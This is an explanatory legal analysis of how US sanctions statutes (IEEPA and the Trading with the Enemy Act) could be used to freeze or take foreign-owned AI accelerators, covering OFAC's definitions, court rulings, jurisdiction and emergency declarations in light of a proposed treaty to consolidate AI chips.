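# Freezing or taking foreign-owned AI chips under US sanctions and trading-with-the-enemy law

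## The two statutes, and what freezing and taking mean for AI chips

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) are the two main US statutes that let a President act against property because a foreign country or national has a stake in it. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, and most US sanctions rest on it. During a declared national emergency, it lets the President freeze foreign-linked property and, in narrow wartime conditions, confiscate it. TWEA dates from 1917, and its main powers now apply only in time of war, when the government can take enemy property for itself. Presidents have used the two statutes to control bank deposits, gold, imports and investment abroad. AI accelerators (AI chips), the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, would be a newer target.

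Suppose a data hall in northern Virginia holds 12,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone cost about $375 million. They draw about 8.4 megawatts, excluding cooling. A Delaware company owns the chips, and a foreign technology group owns that company. A local landlord owns the building, and customers in several countries rent time on the machines over the internet. The US government wants the hall switched off. Nobody there has committed a crime, and the owner does not want to sell.

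### What "switched off" could mean

The government might want to stop anyone from selling the chips, in case they end up with a buyer it trusts even less. It might also want to stop anyone from running them, move them to a site where inspectors can watch them, or destroy them. In most of what follows, immobilising the chips means making sure that nobody uses, sells or moves them, whoever the owner is.

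The law offers two different ways to pursue these aims. A freeze, which sanctions lawyers call blocking, leaves ownership where it was and bars all dealings in the property without the government's permission. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, runs the system. Usually OFAC starts a freeze by adding a person or company to a sanctions list, which blocks whatever property the named party has under US jurisdiction. OFAC can permit otherwise forbidden dealings by issuing a licence, either a specific one for a single applicant or a general one that anybody who fits its terms can rely on. The Virginia landlord, for instance, might want a licence to go on collecting rent. The maximum criminal penalty for ignoring a freeze is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a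 history and legal guide from the Congressional Research Service.

The government can instead change who owns the chips. Vesting transfers title by order to the government, or to someone it picks, without a purchase or a prior court judgment. Forfeiture also makes the government the owner, but a court orders the transfer because the property was involved in a crime. The Virginia owner has committed no crime, so only vesting matters there.

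A freeze is effective at stopping a sale because the buyer, the buyer's bank and the freight company would each break the law by taking part. The government can block the sale without owning the chips.

Stopping use is harder. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, which contains the freezing power, lists "use" among the activities an order can forbid, alongside transfer and transportation, so an order can, on its face, forbid running the chips. But the order binds people, and GPUs that are already running a job will continue until someone obeys the order and stops them. This gap hardly matters for a frozen bank account, because the account is an entry in the books of a bank that has every reason to comply, and the money does nothing while it is frozen. In the Virginia hall, the people with the administrator passwords may work for the foreign parent, possibly from another country.

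A freeze makes it harder to move the chips to a monitored site, because it holds property where it is and moving them by truck would be a dealing that needs a licence. The same statutory list also contains the verbs "direct and compel", and the scope of those words determines whether an official can order the move or only allow it.

Destruction is the aim a freeze serves worst, because the owner still owns the chips and may one day get them back. But they may be worth very little by then. Casey and colleagues put the average length of an IEEPA emergency at nearly nine years, while large companies commonly write servers off over five or six. If a freeze on the Virginia hall lasted as long as the average emergency, the owner would still have full title to the hardware, but hardly anyone would pay for it.

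Taking title solves some of these problems, because a government that owns the chips can sell them, or move them without asking the former owner. IEEPA's confiscation clause, in the wartime conditions where it applies, allows the new holder to use, administer, liquidate or sell the property for the benefit of the United States. But taking ownership doesn't stop a processor any more than freezing it does, and a government that has just acquired 12,000 accelerators may well decide to run them itself. To reduce the total amount of computing, someone would still need to decide to keep the machines off.

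### How freezing and taking came apart

Congress passed TWEA in October 1917, one of 22 statutes in about two years that gave President Wilson control over private property for the First World War. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks and cited section 5(b) of TWEA as his authority, although the country was at peace and most of the transactions he suspended were domestic. Three days later Congress ratified his action and extended section 5(b) to any national emergency that a President declared. The House debated the bill for 38 minutes without having copies of it. In December 1941, during the Second World War, Congress added the vesting power, which let the President take foreign-owned property permanently. Presidents kept these powers through three decades of the Cold War. The emergency that Harry Truman declared in 1950 to put sanctions on North Korea and China later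 served as authority for embargoes on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia, and for Lyndon Johnson's limits on American companies' investment abroad.

By the mid-1970s a Senate committee had found that the United States had technically been in a state of emergency since March 1933. In a 1977 reform, Congress confined TWEA to wartime, except for embargoes already running under it, such as the one on Cuba. For peacetime emergencies it wrote IEEPA, which kept the power to freeze foreign-linked property but not the power to vest it. Congress restored part of the vesting power in October 2001, after Attorney General John Ashcroft asked for "the capacity for more than a freeze" against terrorist money. IEEPA now allows confiscation when the United States is in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack. Casey and colleagues, writing in January 2024, knew of only one use of this power, George W. Bush's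 seizure of Iraqi state funds in March 2003. Freezing, by contrast, is routine. By the same date presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still running.

### Why anyone wants these powers for AI chips

Most of the interest in freezing or taking AI chips comes from people who think governments may need to slow or halt the most advanced AI development, and have noticed that chips are the easiest part of it to control. Anyone can copy a model, which is a file, but training a leading one takes thousands of specialised processors. These are expensive, are made in a handful of factories and, in bulk, need a building with its own electrical substation.

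The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs, restricts some research and gathers the world's AI chips into places where inspectors can see them. Under Article V, each state must bring every "covered chip cluster" in its territory into a declared and monitored facility. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in computing speed or memory. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are joined by fast links, or share a workload. Three standard servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would therefore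 be covered. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the threshold to the cluster at a well-funded university lab.

The number is based on how long training would take. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic pace, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the point at which the draft requires monitoring. They would need two years to reach 10^24, above which the draft bans training. On the same assumptions, the Virginia hall, with 750 times as many chips, would reach 10^24 in about a day.

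Scher and colleagues also accept that the threshold might have to fall to eight. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, which is one reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware. Small clusters could also come to matter because, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. Once a dangerous model exists, controlling only the large data centers is no longer enough. Every cut in the threshold also brings in more owners whom a government must persuade or compel.

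All four aims appear in the draft, some more strongly than others. States have 120 days to locate and consolidate their covered clusters. They must file a register of chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Nobody may transfer chips without 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body, or destroy them unsupervised. If inspectors cannot establish what a facility's chips are doing, the facility must shut down. Barnett describes a last resort in which states cut the power to their own chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. It is less clear whether the chips would survive. Scher and colleagues write that putting them in fewer places would make it easier to "disable" them if a state kept breaking the agreement. The parallel text, *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,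 uses the word "destroy" instead.

Ownership, on the other hand, barely changes. Scher and colleagues say that private owners can keep title. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, such as the Virginia hall, could stay where it is if the operator can fit it with monitoring and security equipment. A cluster of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to a shared site, and its owner would go on using it remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The plan therefore needs a domestic legal power closer to a freeze with authority to move the chips than to confiscation. This matters for the choice between the two statutes because Congress has attached war-related conditions to the power to take title.

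A treaty binds states, but companies own most of the chips. Scher and colleagues write little about how Washington would make an American company comply. In one sentence, they suggest using the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, under which the government can take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The clause sets the terms of a taking, but Congress would have to grant the power to carry one out. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments could buy chips outright or offer subsidised electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites. Other work covers these questions even less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only the MIRI draft included gathering chips into monitored facilities. The paper covers technical feasibility but not legal or commercial obstacles.

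IEEPA and TWEA are attractive because they already exist. An official who wanted to act on the Virginia hall next week could draft an order under IEEPA without waiting for a new statute. The two statutes could also be used against outsiders to the draft treaty, which lets its members impose trade and asset restrictions on anyone who tries to build superintelligence. In the United States, those restrictions would most naturally take the form of IEEPA sanctions.

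No such treaty is close. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to talks on the risks and benefits of superintelligence. Such talks fall far short of an inventory of chip serial numbers. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, set out three approaches to checking AI commitments in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* and judged that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

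The US government restricts Chinese access to American chips mainly through export controls, a separate body of law. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule of 16 November that requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It covers who gets chips, or remote use of them, abroad, and does not let anyone shut down a data centre in Virginia because of who owns it.

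The sanctions statutes start from the owner, and investigators know more about who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. The focus on owners also limits how much the statutes can help a plan like MIRI's. IEEPA's freezing power covers property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest, and TWEA's power to take property is aimed at enemies. If an American company with no foreign stake of any kind owned the same 12,000 chips, the government could not freeze or take them under either statute.

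## Deciding whether chips have a foreign interest and fall under US jurisdiction

Most large companies have some foreign money in them, so the reach of the freezing power depends on how small a foreign stake will do. The U.S. Code allows a freeze on "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Congress set no minimum size for the interest. It didn't require the foreigner to be hostile either, so a Norwegian pension fund's stake counts as much as a Russian arms maker's. (The power to confiscate has stricter wording, and covers only the property "of" foreigners who took part in or helped an attack or hostilities.)

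OFAC defines both "property" and "interest" broadly. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interest* entry for one of the Russia programmes, it defines an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". Its definition of property, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) carries for the Belarus programme, includes leaseholds, "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and interests "present, future, or contingent". Lawyers often attribute those last words to the definition of interest instead, but this makes little difference in practice. A right to receive a machine next year, or to take it if a borrower defaults, already counts as an interest in property.

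OFAC has interpreted these definitions very broadly. In 2006 Hamas, whose property OFAC had already blocked, won the Palestinian legislative election. OFAC decided that Hamas therefore had an interest in the Palestinian Authority's transactions, although a party that wins an election doesn't own the government in any ordinary sense.

### Owners, parents and shareholders

A foreign company that owns chips outright plainly has an interest in them. The Virginia hall is a slightly harder case because its legal owner is an American company, and the foreign parent owns only shares in that company.

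Global Relief Foundation, a charity, made the same kind of argument in 2002. It was an Illinois corporation that worked in about 25 foreign countries and territories, and two of its three directors were foreign nationals. The Treasury had frozen all its assets in December 2001 on suspicion that it supported terrorism. The charity argued that a US corporation is a US citizen and that it alone owned its bank accounts, so no foreigner could have an interest in them.

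In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002), Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, agreed that the charity was American but still ruled against it. He held that "interest" includes a beneficial interest, meaning the enjoyment of property that someone else legally owns, and that what counted was "how assets could be controlled and used". He gave the examples of Osama bin Laden putting his money into an Illinois trust run by a national bank and al Qaeda moving its funds into a Delaware subsidiary. He argued that it would make no sense if the government could freeze al Qaeda's money at a German bank but not at a Delaware company that al Qaeda controlled.

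The Virginia hall closely resembles that Delaware subsidiary. The parent picks the directors, collects the profits and can decide what the chips compute, so it almost certainly has an interest in them. But the subsidiary was a hypothetical, and the ruling rested on the charity spending its money abroad for the benefit of foreigners. A few months later, in a case about Dole Food, the Supreme Court applied the ordinary corporate rule that a parent does not own its subsidiary's assets. A lawyer for the Delaware company would certainly cite that case, but it doesn't undo Easterbrook's reading, because it concerned a different statute, on suing companies that belong to foreign states, and turned on ownership rather than on "any interest".

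If the foreign group holds only 8 percent of the Delaware company and Americans hold the rest, the group still has an indirect interest under OFAC's definition, and that is enough. But on the same reading the government could reach the machines of nearly every listed American company, since nearly all of them have foreign shareholders. No court in the leading cases has gone that far. Easterbrook's emphasis on control and use weighs against this reading, because a passive investor with 8 percent can't decide what a server does. Judge Richard Cudahy, who agreed with the result in Global Relief, wrote separately that the concept of an interest could be "tenuous" in some cases and would need care. A court would probably find a sufficient interest if the minority holder had a veto or a contract for computing time. If the holder were purely passive, the government would have little support beyond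 the literal text and OFAC's definition.

### The 50 Percent Rule

Under guidance that OFAC issued in August 2014, a company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. A sanctioned person's 8 percent stake doesn't trigger this 50 Percent Rule on its own, and neither does control without ownership. The rule determines which companies an existing freeze already covers, even if nobody has named them. People sometimes confuse it with the statutory phrase "any interest", which marks the outer limit of what the President may freeze.

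OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it, and it doesn't multiply stakes down a chain of ownership. Suppose a holding firm owns 40 percent of a company with a GPU cluster, a businessman on OFAC's sanctions list owns 15 percent, and unconnected Americans own the other 45. A second man, sanctioned under a different programme, owns 60 percent of the holding firm. Multiplying would give him 24 percent of the cluster company, and the two sanctioned men 39 percent together. Under OFAC's rule, however, his 60 percent stake makes the whole holding firm blocked, so its full 40 percent counts. Adding the businessman's 15 makes 55 percent, so the cluster company is blocked too. If the second man owned 49 percent of the holding firm instead, none of its 40 percent would count, and the total would be 15.

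At 15 percent, the company is not frozen automatically, but OFAC could still designate it by name if it met the criteria in an executive order. The rule also does not freeze the Virginia hall unless OFAC designates an owner. If OFAC listed the foreign parent, the freeze would immediately cover the Delaware company and its chips.

The 50 Percent Rule concerns only stakes in companies, not in the machines themselves. If a blocked person directly co-owns a rack of servers, OFAC's rules freeze the rack, however small the share. For example, a D.C. Circuit (2026) ruling concerned Francesca Albanese, a United Nations rapporteur whom OFAC sanctioned in July 2025. She and her husband own a condominium in Washington, and OFAC issued a licence to allow its upkeep and sale. A cluster with one sanctioned co-owner would need a similar licence.

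Tracing ownership through holding firms requires documents that the owners may not volunteer. IEEPA lets the President demand sworn information about any past or present foreign interest in property. It also allows a freeze during the investigation, before officials have finished tracing ownership. The Treasury used this power to freeze the assets of Global Relief, a charity, ten months before formally designating it.

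### Buyers who have paid, lenders and lessors

One company often holds title to a machine that another has paid for, lent against or leased. The closest precedents for such hardware are two rulings about industrial furnaces.

In May 1989 Consarc, a New Jersey manufacturer, agreed to sell electron beam furnaces to an Iraqi ministry, which said it would use them to make prosthetics. The ministry paid $1.1 million down. Rafidain, an Iraqi state bank, pledged another $6.4 million from its account in New York, which Consarc could draw on by presenting shipping papers before February 1991. Shortly before the furnaces were due to leave, US officials learned that Iraq wanted them for its nuclear weapons programme, and the Commerce Department revoked the export licences. Iraq then invaded Kuwait, and on 2 August 1990 George H. W. Bush froze all Iraqi interests in property in the United States. Consarc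 sold one furnace to a Japanese company for $1.7 million. OFAC then told it to put the proceeds in a frozen account and hold on to the rest of the goods.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many sanctions challenges, ruled on the money first. Consarc argued that the $6.4 million had become its property before the freeze because Iraq had lied and broken the contract. Judge David Sentelle (1994) disagreed in *Consarc Corporation v. Iraqi Ministry*. On the day of the freeze, the shipping deadline was still six months away. If it passed without a shipment, the pledge would lapse and the money would go back to the Iraqi side. That possibility gave Iraq a contingent interest, which was enough for the freeze to cover the money. Sentelle also held that OFAC could choose its own definition of a property interest rather than borrow one from New York law, and that courts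 should defer to it.

In the next appeal, over the furnaces, Consarc pointed out that Iraq had never held title to them. Iraq had also lost any claim to the $1.1 million deposit, because the government had missed the deadline for appealing that point. Sentelle (1995), in *Consarc Corp. v. U.S. Treasury Dept., Office of Foreign Assets Control*, still ruled for OFAC. He wrote that Iraq had "some interest in the goods" for which it had paid the deposit, and some interest in the transaction. OFAC's rules let a manufacturer recover its goods if Iraq had never held title and the manufacturer put every payment it had received from Iraq into a frozen account, but Consarc hadn't done that with the deposit. The trial judge had released the furnaces because he thought fairness required it, but Sentelle wrote that even a good claim in equity could not override the law.

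The position of a chip vendor would be very similar. Say a server manufacturer in Texas has built 500 GPU servers for a foreign customer that has paid a 15 percent deposit, which is about the share Iraq had paid if the two sums made up the whole price. The manufacturer still has title to the servers and holds them in its warehouse. Under the Consarc rulings the customer has an interest in them, so the government can freeze them. Much of the cost falls on the American manufacturer, which can't sell the servers freely and may have to hand over the deposit to get them released.

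Cash, by contrast, can fall outside a freeze, as a Tenth Circuit case about pipe-making equipment showed. Centrifugal Casting Machine had a $27.4 million contract with an Iraqi state agency and received a 10 percent down payment of $2.7 million through a letter of credit, which is a bank's own promise to pay the seller. After the 1990 freeze, the government claimed the down payment, arguing that Iraq had an interest in it because Iraq could sue the company for not performing the contract. In *Centrifugal Casting Machine Co., Inc. v. American Bank & Trust Co* (1992), Judge Stephanie Seymour rejected this argument because the bank had paid out of its own funds and a lawsuit that Iraq had never filed gave it no property in the company's account. She accepted that courts should read Iraqi interests broadly, but held that the government couldn't create an interest that the ordinary law of letters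 of credit did not recognise.

A December 2020 commentary on *Centrifugal Casting Machine Co Inc v. American Bank & Trust Co* described it as apparently the only published appeals court opinion to reject a freeze on specific property in American hands because the blocked person's interest was inadequate. But Seymour ruled only on the money and had no occasion to consider whether Iraq had an interest in the pipe machinery, so nothing in her opinion would free the servers in Texas.

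A foreign bank that accepts GPUs as collateral has an interest in them from the day it signs, even if the borrower never misses a payment, because OFAC's list of property includes mortgages, pledges and liens. None of these rulings concerns a lien on machinery, but the 1994 Consarc ruling supports the government's position, since the bank's right to take the chips is the kind of contingent right that Sentelle thought sufficient. A foreign loan could therefore bring a cluster with only American shareholders within the statute. Although the lien meets the statute's wording, a judge might balk at shutting down the borrower's machines over the nationality of a lender who has no say in running them, particularly when OFAC could just freeze the repayments.

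Leased chips are easier to classify. A foreign lessor still owns the servers it rents out. A foreign lessee has possession and use of the servers, which comfortably fits an interest "of any nature whatsoever". A foreign landlord who owns only the building has no interest in a tenant's chips unless the lease gives the landlord a lien on them.

### Customers who only rent time

A cloud customer has the weakest connection to the hardware. It pays for computing over the internet, may never learn which chips ran its job, and usually can't object if the provider moves the job to another data hall.

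The most useful authority here is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a Fifth Circuit case about cryptocurrency. In 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum network that pooled and shuffled deposits so that outsiders couldn't trace them. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The developers had made some of the programs "immutable", meaning that nobody, including the developers, could change or remove them. Six users sued. Judge Don Willett, writing for the court, held that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody could own programs nobody controlled. He contrasted them with a vending machine, whose owner can unplug, move or destroy it. A GPU's owner can obviously do the same, so the main holding is no obstacle to freezing hardware.

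The government's fallback argument is more relevant to the cloud. It said the programs were at least "services", which OFAC lists as property. Willett answered that a homeowner may own a right to have the trash collected without owning the person who collects it. By the same reasoning, a foreign cloud customer owns a right to some computing but not the computers.

OFAC could still freeze the contract, because its list of property types also includes contracts. Suppose an American company with no foreign stakeholders owned the Virginia hall and rented a third of it, with 4,000 chips, to a foreign AI lab. If OFAC designated the lab, the operator would have to cut it off, but could rent the chips to someone else the next day. The government would have a better argument for freezing the chips themselves if the lab had reserved particular machines for three years, because that is close to a lease,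 though no court has ruled on the question.

### How much weight OFAC's definitions still carry

Sentelle deferred to OFAC in both Consarc cases because of *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in June 2024, so judges must now find the best reading themselves. Willett did so in the Tornado Cash case, and faulted the trial judge for giving OFAC's definition of property extra deference.

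*Consarc* is still good law, although it lost some of its support when *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. The Supreme Court wrote in *Loper Bright* that past decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedent, so *Consarc* still binds federal judges in Washington. Judge Sentelle also wrote in the 1995 *Consarc* opinion that the plain meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case. Even without deferring to OFAC, a judge could easily find that a customer who has made a $1.1 million down payment on a furnace has "any interest" in it.

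The government can also argue that Congress let the executive define "interest". IEEPA authorises the President to issue "regulations prescribing definitions", a clause Judge Sentelle relied on in 1994, and *Loper Bright* left room for statutes in which Congress expressly tells an agency to define a term. An owner would reply that the clause never mentions "interest" and covers only definitions "necessary" for using IEEPA's powers. Judge Willett noted the problem but didn't resolve it.

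The D.C. Circuit has left open a related issue, whether OFAC deserves deference about its own rules. In July, *Diegelmann v. Bessent* (Katsas, 2026) upheld sanctions on two German traders who had bought gold bars and other precious metals from Russian clients. The court read OFAC's rule with the help of a dictionary and agreed with OFAC on the point the traders had properly raised, so it didn't need to decide the deference issue. It did repeat that review of the agency's decisions is "extremely deferential" in matters of national security. *Breaking the Black Box* (Huang, 2026) argues that closer judicial review of OFAC is long overdue and would not violate the separation of powers.

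The Supreme Court has meanwhile become more willing to limit IEEPA. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it struck down President Trump's tariffs under the statute. May (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement*, attributes the result to the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authority from Congress before it claims a power of great economic importance. The case was about taxing imports, so it doesn't change what counts as a foreign interest. But an order that relied on passive foreign shareholdings to freeze the machines of most American cloud companies would face the same objection. For an outright foreign owner, or the parent of the Delaware company, the loss of *Chevron* probably changes very little. It weakens the government's position most in cases involving passive shareholders, lenders and cloud customers, where the government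 depends heavily on OFAC's definitions.

### Where the chips are and who holds them

Even a 100 percent foreign stake in the chips isn't enough without US jurisdiction. IEEPA applies to dealings "by any person, or with respect to any property" subject to US jurisdiction, so either the chips or someone dealing with them must be subject to it. Presidents usually write blocking orders with similar limits. *Vassiliades v. Blinken*, a 2025 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes a typical order against Russia, which covers property "within the United States" and property under the control of "any United States person".

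OFAC's rules generally define a US person as a US citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone in the United States. A company's foreign branches are part of the company, so the Frankfurt branch of an American cloud provider must obey a blocking order. A subsidiary that the provider has incorporated in Germany is a separate German company, and most sanctions programmes do not require it to obey the order. OFAC's Cuba and Iran rules are exceptions that also cover foreign subsidiaries.

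Suppose OFAC has designated a foreign technology group that keeps identical servers in several places.

| Location of the servers | Who holds them | Does the freeze apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The group's own staff | Yes, because of the location |
| Frankfurt | A branch of a US cloud provider | Yes, because a US person holds them |
| Frankfurt | A German subsidiary of the same provider | Usually not |
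| Malaysia | The group's own staff | No |
| A repair shop in California | An independent contractor | Yes, for as long as they are there |

The servers in California might have come from the Malaysian hall. Standard blocking orders also cover property that enters the United States after they take effect, so the group would lose the use of any machine it sent there for repair.

OFAC can't freeze the Malaysian servers because they aren't in the United States and no US person holds them. Nvidia designed the chips in California, but that doesn't matter because OFAC's jurisdiction depends on where property is and who holds it, whereas export-control law claims continuing authority over American technology abroad. The designation would still stop American companies from selling the group spare parts or software support, and banks in New York would freeze its dollar payments passing through them.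 But nobody in Malaysia would have a duty under US sanctions law to switch the servers off, so they could keep running.

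## Declaring the emergency and writing the blocking order

The President can freeze the chips in the Virginia hall under IEEPA because the hall is in the United States and has a foreign owner, but he must first declare a national emergency connected to the chips. Section 1701 of the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter requires the emergency to concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source wholly or in "substantial part" outside the United States.

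Declaring the emergency takes little paperwork. Under the United States Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* (2009), the President must immediately send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register. The Code's *Exercise of Emergency Powers and Authorities* bars him from using any emergency power until he has specified the law that grants it. IEEPA also requires him to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", to report at once on the threat and the countries he is acting against, and to report again every six months.

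A single executive order usually covers most of the process, from declaring the emergency to delegating the powers. On 26 August 2026 Trump signed an order on foreign equipment in the power grid, which the Federal Register published five days later as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). Its first section declares the emergency, the second lists the prohibitions, and the third gives the powers to the Secretary of Energy. An order freezing property would normally give them to the Treasury instead, and OFAC would then publish the names of the sanctioned parties, write regulations and issue licences.

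An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it in the 90 days before the anniversary, according to a message to the Senate in congress.wiki's *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency That Was Originally Declared* (2026). Congress can end an emergency sooner only through a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

### Does AI hardware fit the threat test?

A cluster that a foreign military uses to design weapons clearly falls under section 1701. A data hall in Virginia whose parent company supplies that military probably does too, because the threat still comes from the foreign government, and section 1701 concerns the source of the threat rather than the location of the property.

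MIRI's researchers worry about superhuman AI whoever builds it, and American companies do much of the building, so the danger fits poorly under a law aimed at foreign threats. A President could argue that foreign laboratories account for a "substantial part" of the danger, and the phrase would probably cover them. But he would struggle to explain how freezing a Norwegian pension fund's servers deals with the threat while larger American clusters keep running.

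At least one court has enforced the statute's words "deal with". In May 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down the tariffs Trump imposed over drug trafficking because they put pressure on foreign governments instead of dealing with the trafficking. The Supreme Court later decided the case on another ground, so the question is still open. A President who froze a neutral country's chips to push its government into a treaty like MIRI's would face the same argument. But he would have a decent answer, because in 1981 the Supreme Court accepted that frozen Iranian assets could serve as a "bargaining chip".

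Judges rarely second-guess the declaration. The law firm WilmerHale's *Limits of IEEPA’s Designation Authority* describes a challenge to Ronald Reagan's 1985 emergency over Nicaragua, in which the court concluded that it could not judge the threat without making foreign policy itself. WilmerHale still thinks a challenge might succeed if the emergency has no rational connection to the sanctioned company.

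That opening matters most when a President reuses an old emergency. Section 1701(b) lets him use the powers only against the declared threat and requires a new declaration for a new threat. He couldn't use an emergency about foreign hackers to freeze chips over the risk of runaway AI. But he could sign a new declaration, so section 1701(b) is a weak obstacle for a President who is willing to say what he is worried about.

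### Emergencies already in force

Four existing emergencies relate closely enough to AI hardware that an official might try to use them. Trump renewed all four in 2026, and each now runs into 2027.

The cyber emergency dates from 2015 and concerns malicious online activity by people abroad. Trump extended it in March, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). OFAC already uses it against companies that rent out servers. In February 2025, it sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company, for serving the LockBit ransomware gang. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI also relied on this emergency to have the Commerce Department propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The cyber emergency would suit the Virginia hall if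 the owner or its customers were hacking people, but ownership by a rival power isn't in itself malicious cyber activity.

The technology supply-chain emergency, declared in 2019, concerns foreign technology that could make American networks vulnerable. Trump extended it in May (*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Securing the Information*, Federal Register, 2026). It fits a foreign-owned cloud service that sells to Americans, but it fits the chips themselves less well, because Nvidia designs H100s in California and nobody suspects the Virginia owner of building a backdoor into them.

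The emergency over Chinese military companies is less useful here than it sounds. According to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Threat From Securities* (2025), the threat is American money flowing into securities that finance certain Chinese companies. The resulting order bars Americans from trading those companies' shares but does not block the companies' own property, so a company on the list could still own and run the Virginia hall. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported the latest one-year extension in November in *美国将禁止投资据称与中国军队有关联的公司的禁令延长一年* (2026).

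The outbound-investment emergency has the closest wording. Biden declared it in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and Trump extended it in August. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026) describes the threat as rival countries' progress in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking abilities. A Chinese group training models in Virginia for its government fits that description. The existing measures cover only American investments, but a President can add new measures to an old emergency, as presidents have done with five further orders under the cyber emergency.

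A careful lawyer would probably still recommend a fresh declaration that names foreign-controlled AI computing as the threat. Issuing one takes very little effort and removes the argument that the President is relying on an emergency declared for another purpose.

### Three ways to write the order

A blocking order for AI chips can name owners, cover a whole category of property, or hold property in place while officials investigate.

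| Design | Speed | Evidence needed | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming owners | Immediate if the order lists the names; often months if OFAC must build a case | A file on each owner, showing that it meets the order's criteria | Lowest |
| Blocking a category | A day to sign, months to write rules | Reasons why the whole class is dangerous | Highest, especially if it catches friendly owners |
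| Blocking during an investigation | Days | Little; the statute sets no threshold | Moderate, and greater the longer it lasts |

OFAC ordinarily blocks property by naming its owners, and under the 50 Percent Rule, naming the Virginia hall's foreign parent would be enough. A court would look for a reasonable link between the evidence and the decision. This method works only if officials know who the owners are. An owner who expects sanctions can also sell down to 49 percent, and OFAC would then have to name the company separately.

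A category order would cover a new shell company from the day it was created, so the government wouldn't have to name each one. The order might apply, for example, to every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in which a national of a listed country has an interest. Owners would have to come forward and apply for licences, which would also help investigators, who don't know where most chips are.

The power-grid order is the best recent model for an order on AI chips. It forbids buying, importing, transferring or installing foreign-made grid equipment, but only where the transaction involves a foreign interest and the Secretary of Energy has found both a link to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and a serious risk. Covered entities include governments under a US arms embargo and the companies they control or have jurisdiction over. The Secretary has 120 days to issue rules as needed and may exempt vendors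 he trusts.

The grid order also covers equipment that was already running when Trump signed it. The Secretary can set conditions on its continued use, up to disconnection and removal, after considering reliability, safety and whether secure replacements are available. An order on AI chips could use the same structure, but it would need a different trigger, because the grid order applies based on who made or supplied the equipment. AI chips usually come from American companies using a Taiwanese factory, and the concern is who owns or uses them.

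Congress added the power to block assets during an investigation in October 2001, in the same law that restored the power to confiscate. The investigation power suits AI hardware because the owner could otherwise sell or ship the chips while OFAC traced ownership through holding companies. The main legal problem is that the statute sets no deadline for ending such a block. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity that it suspected of funding Hamas. Three and a half years later a federal judge ruled that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment because it interfered with an American corporation's possession of its property. WilmerHale notes that courts disagree, and some have held that a freeze isn't a seizure.

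The Delaware company could make the KindHearts argument, because it is also an American corporation. The sensible course for the government would be to use the investigation block for a few weeks, to stop the chips from leaving, and then name the parent. A three-year investigation would be almost as bad as confiscation for the owner, because the machines lose value every month.

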